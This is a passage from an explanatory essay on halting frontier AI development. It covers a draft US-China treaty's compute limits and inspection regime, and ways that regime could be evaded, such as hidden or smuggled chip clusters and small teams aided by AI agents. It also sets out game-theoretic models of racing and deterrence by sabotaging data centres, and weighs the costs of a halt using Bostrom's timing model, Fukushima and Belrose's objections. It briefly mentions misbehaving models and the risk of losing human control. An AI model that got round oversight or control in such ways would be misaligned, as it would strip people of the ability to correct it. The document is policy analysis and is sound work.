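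A government can remove the antitrust obstacle by ordering the pause itself or by granting an exemption. In 2020 the US government used an emergency law to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. AI companies therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for government help with a slowdown, even if some also hope to shape the rules.

### Calls from inside the industry

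The employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. Someone can favour that effort and still think a slowdown is probably unnecessary. Companies need these employees to build models, and a researcher who worries that people at a rival company are reckless can now see that many people there signed the same letter.

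Chief executives followed in September, when Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that these calls came after Jacob Coxon, a leading Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that everyone might die soon if AI progress didn't slow. Altman told Fortune that AI regulations and standards were "not at a place" to continue.

These endorsements make a joint slowdown easier to propose, because no company has to fear looking weak by raising it first. But the executives didn't agree on a start date, a length or a test that would trigger a pause, and none of them could hold another to what he had said.

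Companies also need their governments to support a halt. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he said it would help China catch up, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that restrictions by individual companies or countries would struggle to last until China, the United States and the major developers all joined the same talks. In his view, slowing down only works for a side that believes the other will slow down too.

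### How long could one country stop alone?

A country with a lead can stop for a while without falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. In December 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American models on the market. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is probably wider.

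Let L be the American lead in months. Suppose American companies slow down by a factor of k while Chinese companies continue at their usual speed. The Chinese companies draw level after t months, when t = L + t/k, which gives

t = Lk/(k − 1)

If the United States has a six-month lead over China, it can stop development for six months before China catches up. It can instead continue at half speed (k = 2) for 12 months, or at two-thirds speed (k = 1.5) for 18. In each case, it gives up six months of progress. A country acting alone can spread its delay over a longer period, but the total delay can't exceed its lead.

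The limit is less exact in practice. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training their own on the American models' answers, so they might slow down if they had fewer new models to copy. Theft of model weights or algorithms could wipe out the lead at once.

The size of the American lead is central to a disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small, though he acknowledges Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Amodei's September essay also discussed pacing AI globally. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary because the many years of slowdown he wants would far outlast the American lead.

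Amodei's own figures seem to support the AI Futures Project on this point. He hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, but a six-month lead could provide that only if safety research ran at least twice as fast. At double speed, a six-month stop would produce a year of work, leaving three of the four missing years in the toy model.

The United States could try to lengthen its lead by keeping advanced chips from China and guarding its models more closely. The AI Futures Project would try to slow China down if negotiations failed. Doing so earlier could make negotiations harder. A day after Trump and Xi met in November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American curbs on AI chips were among the things analysts expected to test the two countries' improved relations.

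Even a halt by both countries would be temporary if it bound nobody else. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want a treaty that covers the whole world.

### What a treaty would ban

The main limits in their draft treaty count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
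| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10²³ on a model that already exists | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit would prevent developers from training a new model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose operations because inspectors can count them.

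The draft also bans research that would undermine these limits, including work on much more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across hidden sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as the work didn't advance general capabilities.

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and either country could veto any decision. A technical body under the council could respond quickly to a warning by tightening the thresholds immediately in an emergency. But the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, which either country could block.

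The treaty might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a several-year record of solving alignment problems and strong protection against misuse. The two governments would still have to agree on when researchers had met these conditions.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. The draft would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to declare it and, within 120 days, house it at a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

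Officials would compare the owners' declarations with sales records. They would look for large undeclared sites in satellite images and electricity data, since 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. Then they would visit any suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features.

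Small clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to break the rules. Combining the draft's estimates gives the following schedule:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Planned date for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

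Inspectors would find clusters of most sizes at about the time they could finish a forbidden run, which leaves very little room for delay. One late discovery wouldn't necessarily be disastrous, because the limit is meant to be well below the dangerous level. Several undiscovered clusters running for months would be more serious.

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If officials missed 1% of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, anyone who gathered them in one place could break the limit in 12 days. China also makes some AI chips. The hardest case is a government that hides chips itself, because its own police and record-keepers, whom inspectors rely on, would be helping to conceal them.

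### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they would have to check whether the chips were training new models or only running finished ones. A busy data centre wouldn't be evidence of cheating, because existing AI services could continue during a halt.

One method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Large training runs have usually required chips to exchange data very quickly, but inference can run with much slower connections, so slow cables can prevent large training runs while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether they get the same results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

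Slow cables are a weaker safeguard against reinforcement learning. A model spends much of this training attempting tasks, which is inference, and researchers have already run such training over ordinary internet connections. Monitors built into the chips could eventually help, but according to the draft, reliable ones will probably take another two to five years, and inspectors would have to be on site until then.

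Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. The draft treaty therefore allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This compromise makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also makes those sites an obvious place to break it.

For training runs between the two thresholds, developers would show inspectors their code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would probably catch an oversized run or an unfamiliar technique. The inspections would also expose trade secrets to a rival country, although inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

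### Checking research and suspected cheating

Better algorithms are harder to detect than data centres, so under the draft, officials would monitor the people who invent them. They would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical researchers in 2025, with perhaps only hundreds of them critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies could plausibly follow a group of that size.

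Efforts to enforce a halt could still miss a few people with ordinary computers, especially if they were exploring a different approach to AI. AI agents make this problem worse because they already do a growing share of AI research, so a small secret team could accomplish more than its size suggests. Interviews with former colleagues won't reveal a project that has hardly any human staff.

Whistleblowers might expose a secret project. It could need builders, technicians and suppliers as well as scientists, and any of them might be frightened of what they were helping to make. The draft would protect people who report violations and offer asylum to them and their families.

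If evidence pointed to a hidden site, a country could ask for a *challenge inspection*, and the inspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft treaty partly models these inspections, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The AI treaty would need a similar rule. Even without one, a veto would be some evidence of a violation, since a country with nothing to hide has less reason to block an inspection.

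### Why a limit on computing power weakens

As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. If that continued through the four-year halt in the toy model, a training run at the legal limit would by the end reach the capability that took 81 times as much computing power at the start (3⁴). If the requirement fell to a sixth each year, the figure would be about 1,300 times.

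The limit on undeclared clusters would weaken too. With a threefold improvement each year, one H100 could do work that first required 16 after about two and a half years. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers, which might be impossible and would be very intrusive.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing power. If the research ban held improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, one chip would need more than ten years to match the original 16, so even an imperfect ban could gain a useful amount of time. But progress can come in jumps. The invention of the transformer may have cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary improvement, and inspectors might not hear about the next such invention until someone had used it.

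Open-weight models cause a different problem, because a treaty can't recall them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The draft lets people keep using such models but forbids further training beyond 10²³ operations. This limit would be difficult to enforce, because sixteen H100s, a cluster small enough to go undeclared, could reach it in about 73 days. The largest models need more memory for training than such a cluster has, but smaller ones would fit.

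People can also get more out of a model without further training, by giving it better instructions, more tools or more time to work. The draft mostly doesn't restrict this. It was written in August 2025 on the assumption that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. That assumption no longer looks safe, since AI now writes most of the leading companies' code. A treaty signed today would also need rules on using existing models for AI research, which inspectors would find harder to check than a ban on large training runs.

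The draft therefore makes a strong case for halting early. It warns that monitoring could become more expensive or even impossible as capabilities advance, and it assumes that the most dangerous models don't yet exist.

### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky once gave a version of this problem as a reason a halt would not save the world. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that humanity couldn't simply decide not to build artificial general intelligence, because chips were everywhere and researchers kept improving and publishing their algorithms. He expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline.

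In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is closer to Yudkowsky's 2022 position than it sounds, because he had made an exception then for a severe worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. The draft treaty, written by his colleagues at MIRI, is meant to stop both. He still didn't think voluntary restraint by the leading companies would be enough. In March 2023 he had already called in TIME for a worldwide moratorium, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

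The change was therefore more about what people should attempt than what would work. His earlier argument still counts against a weak treaty. Anyone who thinks governments can control chips but can't slow algorithmic progress should expect the deadline to keep approaching, as he did in 2022.

### Would each side stop if the other did?

A government can use checks to find out whether its rival has stopped. Whether it then wants to stop too depends on its incentives, which people describe in three ways.

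In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint halt to a race. In a *trust problem*, each side would rather stop if the other did too, and races only because it isn't sure the other will. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a trust problem. If superintelligence is powerful enough to give one country a decisive military advantage, they reason, it is also powerful enough to make racing dangerous, because a race could provoke a war, lead to a loss of human control over the superintelligence, or undermine democracy in the winning country.

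A simple model shows when one situation becomes the other. Suppose a government assigns a value of 1 to building superintelligence first and safely, 0.7 to a joint halt, 0.2 to a rival building it first and safely, and 0 to a disaster. Let d be the probability that whoever builds it causes a disaster. If two countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

A government that races while its rival has stopped can expect 1 − d. This is more than the 0.7 it would get from a joint halt if d is below 30%, so it will race even against a rival it trusts completely. Above 30%, it prefers the joint halt but must decide how far to trust its rival. If its rival is certain to race, it does better by racing at any value of d short of certain disaster. The confidence it needs before stopping is:

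| Chance of disaster (d) | Confidence needed that the rival will stop |
|---|---|
| 20% | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 14% |

The values are invented, but they show why a warning could matter even if verification stays imperfect. A warning that raised both governments' estimate of d from 20% to 50% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust problem. Raising it to 80% would make even rather poor checks good enough. But if only one government believed the warning, the other would keep racing, and the first would have to decide whether to race too.

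Verification can help in a prisoner's dilemma too. If each side can detect cheating early enough to restart its own programme, neither can race alone for long. They are then choosing between a joint halt and a race that both would like to avoid.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a third possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter states from making such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

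Deterrence of this kind has the advantage of not requiring trust or a treaty. But a state has to notice the project in time and be able to damage it. A better algorithm is harder to see than a missile, and engineers can restore a model from a copy in another building. The two sides might also disagree about when a rival's ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. If that line is too vague, both can keep advancing towards it, and a mistaken strike could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

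The draft treaty combines verification with the threat of sabotage. It allows cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes against a project heading for superintelligence, normally only after sanctions or other pressure has failed. Other members promise not to retaliate if an attack is limited and necessary. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while another country is bombing its data centres. Gathering chips at declared sites would make them easier to destroy, which makes the threat more credible but gives a suspicious government another reason not to sign.

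### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly said it would halt AI development if the other did. Trump put winning first in his September remarks, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the trust problem. TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the American executives' calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

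China may still have been willing to slow down on other terms. Amodei's essay had said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world, and China was unlikely to welcome a slowdown presented partly as a way to keep it in second place.

China's tone soon changed. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). By 28 September, China was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue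 with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

The channel could shorten the time to halt by warning the other government sooner. It might also lead developers in one country to look for a fault that had appeared in the other, as OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to do. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an embarrassing accident to its main rival. Bessent expected the November dialogue to cover methods of testing models as well, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

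Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement does not limit how capable either country's AI may become.

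MIRI researchers expected governments to begin with modest steps like these. Under their staged plan, the two countries would set up secure communication channels well before any limits on training. They would also exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps.

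An AI treaty might take too long to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START I treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If an AI treaty took a third of that time, negotiations that began after the first sign of a destructive swarm would outlast Amodei's 6 to 12 months of warning by at least two years. To use such a warning, governments would need either most of the treaty ready beforehand or a short emergency halt that both sides could begin while they negotiated the rest.

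## What does a halt cost?

For as long as a treaty or an emergency order halts AI development, AI companies lose money and time, and everyone else waits longer for whatever better AI would have brought, which might include treatments for diseases that are killing people now. A badly designed halt could also leave the world in more danger than before.

### What companies lose

Idle hardware is the easiest loss to price. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $3.1 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them unused wastes about $1.7 million a day, or $72 million in six weeks, not counting buildings and staff. A company can avoid much of this loss by using the chips to serve customers or do safety research.

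Precautions take computing power as well. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Suppose a company spends 64% of its computing power on research and development, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and half of that is inference it has to monitor. Monitoring would then take about 6% of the company's total. A company whose computing power triples every year would add that much in about three weeks.

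Staff are scarcer than chips. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Companies worry most about falling behind. Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Prospectuses list even minor and unlikely risks, so this is weak evidence that the loss is large.

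Events in 2026 suggest that a company can withstand a short pause. OpenAI's summer pause delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks, but the launch still gave the company momentum. By 19 September, a week after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter that momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

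A four-year halt could bankrupt a company in Anthropic's financial position unless its suppliers agreed to new terms or a government covered part of the loss. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months and has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure. If those commitments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $90 billion a year, about twice its current annual revenue. It can pay that only if its revenue keeps growing fast.

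### How investors reacted to Anthropic's delay

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model.

The opening price is weak evidence that investors like pauses. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and opening prices are noisy. Amodei's essay also proposed a law that would bind Anthropic's competitors, which investors may have welcomed. Some investors may already have known about the delay. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. If that was the same delay, the essay gave investors little new information about it.

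Investors seem to care about growth. In October, Peers wrote in *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* that slower revenue growth in the third quarter would probably limit Anthropic's valuation. Most likely, shareholders will accept a delay that is too short to affect sales. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and the market's response to an extension would be more informative.

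### What everyone else loses

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Many of them might live if AI made medical research much faster, and a richer world could relieve much poverty. Amodei gives this as a reason for building AI. He wrote in September that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits", though he called building it too fast reckless.

A halt on frontier development wouldn't take away the AI that people already have, so the loss is the difference between what existing models can do and what better ones would have done. In medicine, that difference may be small for a while. New drugs must go through clinical trials, and if current models already produce more drug candidates than hospitals can test, a better model won't get new drugs to patients much sooner. Over ten or twenty years the loss could be enormous, especially if superintelligence could do what its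 enthusiasts hope.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the fullest attempt to weigh those deaths against the danger of haste. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might go wrong, but the patient could die while waiting for a better surgeon.

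He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in any year is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life when

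(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In practice people can also launch later, after more safety research. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and k the rate at which research shrinks the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's assumptions imply that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

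(m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

and then go ahead. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column from the formula.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk at which to go ahead | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
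| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest recommended waits in the model come when safety research makes steady but moderate progress. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. With 10% progress a year, the model's recommendation is to go ahead even at a 19% chance of killing everybody.

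### Which assumptions lengthen the pause

In Bostrom's refined calculations, people should wait longer if they care less about distant years, because centuries of extra life are then worth less to them. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and research removes 1% of it a year. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should wait less. Aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens the wait somewhat.

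His best-known recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a version of the model in which the speed of research changes. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the dangerous system itself. In one scenario they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

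Each of those pauses ends exactly when one of his assumed stages ends, so the advice to pause only briefly depends heavily on the guess that fast progress ends after about 15 months. If researchers kept up the 25% rate for three years, a longer pause would be worthwhile.

The death rate before superintelligence also affects how long the best pause is. If other medical advances cut that rate to 1 in 1,400 and people discount the future at only 1.5% a year, the best pause in the same scenario grows to about 5 years for a starting risk of 20% and 15 years for 50%. So governments could make a halt less harmful by letting existing AI keep working on medicine, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

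Bostrom's simplest assumption also biases the result towards haste. He assumes that everyone is equally likely to die in any year, with 2.5% of people dying each year. The actual figure is 62 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion, or less than 0.8%, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. About a third as many people would die during a short delay as his model implies. If the model uses the real death rate, which rises slowly as today's population ages, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly nine years.

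He acknowledges that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable. A society that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more.

In a version of his model with safety tests, Bostrom finds that launching on a fixed date is worse than letting the test results set the date, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a late one if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years. This supports ending a halt when the system meets set criteria instead of on a set date, provided the people in charge will act on a failed test.

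Häggström thinks Bostrom is arguing for acceleration, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the interests of existing people obviously shouldn't be the whole basis for society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people who might live thousands of years from now. That describes governments accurately, but it doesn't show that their view is right.

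### What changes if future people count

Bostrom (2003) gave the classic argument for patience in *Astronomical Waste*. He calculated how many people could live around other stars if humanity eventually settled them. Even on his most cautious figures, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

He concluded that this was an argument against extreme haste, though it sounds like one in favour. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would use up a minute part of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so for someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

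The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that people who count only existing lives would have to balance speed against safety. The 2026 paper works out that balance and leaves future generations for later work. A reader who takes only its conclusion could easily miss how much that conclusion depends on counting only existing people.

A halt can be harmful even from the viewpoint of someone who cares about future generations, because other dangers continue in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from launching superintelligence against the risk of some other catastrophe happening first. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and similar dangers together have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and superintelligence would remove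 that danger, then each year of waiting has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### The break-even for one year

How much safer does a year's delay have to make the world to be worth it? Suppose that:

- 8.2 billion people are alive and 62 million die each year;
- a safe superintelligence would end nearly all those deaths as soon as it arrived;
- launching it now has a 20% chance of killing everyone;
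- only people alive today count, and each life counts equally.

During a year's delay, 62 million people die whom a successful launch would have saved. A launch has an 80% chance of success, so the expected loss is about 50 million lives. Lowering the risk by one percentage point saves an expected 82 million lives. The delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the risk by 0.6 points, from 20% to 19.4%.

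| What counts | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People alive today, if AI would end nearly all deaths | 0.6 percentage points |
| People alive today, if AI would add 20 years to each life | 0.2 points |
| All future people, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers | 0.08 points |
| All future people, with no other dangers | 0.0000001 points |

The second row is in years of life. Each person who dies during the delay misses 20 extra years, while in a catastrophe everyone loses 60 years.

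A halt easily passes even the strictest of these tests if safety researchers make decent progress. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If a year cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the benefit would be more than 15 times the loss from the delay. The test is harder to pass if the risk is already low or research has stalled. If the risk were 1% and a year's work removed a tenth of it, the reduction would be only 0.1 percentage points.

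The calculation leaves out money, people's fear of dying in a catastrophe and the halt's political effects. It also assumes that superintelligence would arrive on the day the halt began. If superintelligence were still three years away, a year's halt would postpone the benefits by a year, but some of the people who die in that time would have died before it arrived anyway.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

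Japan's nuclear shutdown is one of the few halts whose death toll economists have tried to estimate. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, operators shut down their reactors one by one for inspection, and within 14 months none was running. Utilities burned imported coal, oil and gas instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied people who could no longer afford to heat their homes as much. Electricity prices rose by different amounts across regions because some had depended more on nuclear power. The economists used these differences to estimate how much households cut their electricity use, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result.

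After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and replaced their output with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. "Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" estimates that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities. Those cities held 28% of the population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country was affected in the same way. The evacuation was blamed for 1,232 deaths. On these figures, the shutdown killed more people than the accident, even before counting deaths from the air pollution caused by the extra fuel.

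The comparison is slightly biased against the shutdown. A government stops its reactors to prevent the next accident, so the right comparison is with the harm another accident might have done, multiplied by its probability, and nobody knows that figure. Still, the study shows that a halt can kill people whom no one thinks of as its victims, such as elderly people who die in cold homes and don't appear in reports on nuclear safety.

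The Japanese lost cheap electricity that they already depended on. An AI halt would cause a comparable loss only if it shut down existing models, which is a good reason to limit it to training and leave tested services running.

### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

Some opponents think a halt would increase the danger from AI or replace it with something as bad. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) is an early and influential version of this argument. She thinks that governments very probably can't agree on a worldwide pause, and that pauses in a few places would do harm. She would oppose a worldwide pause even if it worked.

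One of her reasons was the effect she expected a pause to have on alignment research. Before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and Belrose thinks much of the theory they produced was misleading. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would take hold because nobody could test them.

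This part of her argument has weakened the most since she made it, because researchers now have misbehaving models they can keep studying during a halt. Her worry could apply again late in a very long halt, when researchers have little left to learn from those models.

### Compute overhang

Belrose also feared that progress after a pause would be dangerously fast. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that gradual progress lets people find faults in fairly simple systems before they build more powerful ones, and that a pause that leaves an overhang replaces that gradual progress with a sudden jump.

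The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. If developers can't train new models for two years but their computing power keeps tripling every year, their first training run afterwards could use nine times as much computing power as before. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, the combined effect would be 81-fold. There would be almost no jump if the halt also covered chips and research.

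A sudden halt couldn't entirely avoid a hardware overhang, because companies have already signed contracts for a lot of hardware. Data centres would continue to be built under Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments well into a halt, unless someone cancelled those commitments. Over a longer period, investors would have less reason to pay for chips that nobody could use for training, so the overhang would probably grow more slowly than past trends suggest.

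Anthropic's delay in November shows the same effect on a small scale. The company's research continues while the training run is on hold, so the pause has little downside but also little benefit.

Governments could control an overhang by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps after a halt, with safety tests at each step. This works only if the halt ends on purpose. If it ends because a government leaves the treaty or a company cheats, everyone will be in a hurry and nobody will be enforcing the steps. Worse, Bostrom adds, a halt could last until ordinary home computers can run dangerous models, after which no government could control those models.

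### Development by less careful people

A halt can also change who builds the dangerous systems. *Pause For Thought* points out that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. If enforcement is weak, the halt holds them back while others continue. Bostrom thinks development might go underground or move to less cooperative countries. If the rules exempted national security, development might move into military laboratories, which would have less outside scrutiny, more interest in weapons and perhaps less skill at alignment.

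The pauses of 2026 are a weak test of whether a halt lets careless rivals get ahead. Google and xAI kept working while OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their training, but the pauses were too short for any rival to gain much. OpenAI also improved its security after its pauses, which its competitors didn't have to do. Few people would want the same two companies to pause for years, though that would be a much better test.

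Whether this effect outweighs the benefit of a halt depends on how much less careful the newcomers would be and how far behind they are. If the newcomers need three years to catch up, the careful companies have three years to find a fix and share it. The danger is greatest when the newcomers are close behind and would not use the fix even if they had it.

### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Belrose's most serious objection is that a successful pause could lead to tyranny. In the discussion under her essay, she put the chance of that at roughly 30–40% if a worldwide pause worked, because she thinks it would very likely need a world government. She put the chance of catastrophe from a failure of alignment at only 1–2%. On those estimates, a successful pause would do far more harm than good, even if it removed all the risk from AI.

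The high figure for tyranny matters more than the low figure for alignment. Someone who thinks misalignment has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would still reject a pause that carried a 30% chance of permanent dictatorship. One of Belrose's critics replied that treaties have mostly contained nuclear weapons without producing a world government. Belrose accepted that an ordinary treaty with inspections was possible, but thought it unlikely to be enough.

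Those on her critic's side can defend later, more specific proposals, such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It gives the United States and China each a veto, so no single authority could easily take over the enforcement. If such a treaty carried a 2% chance of leading to tyranny but cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10%, it would be well worth having. But the enforcers would need more power the longer the halt lasted, because they would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers as AI methods improved.

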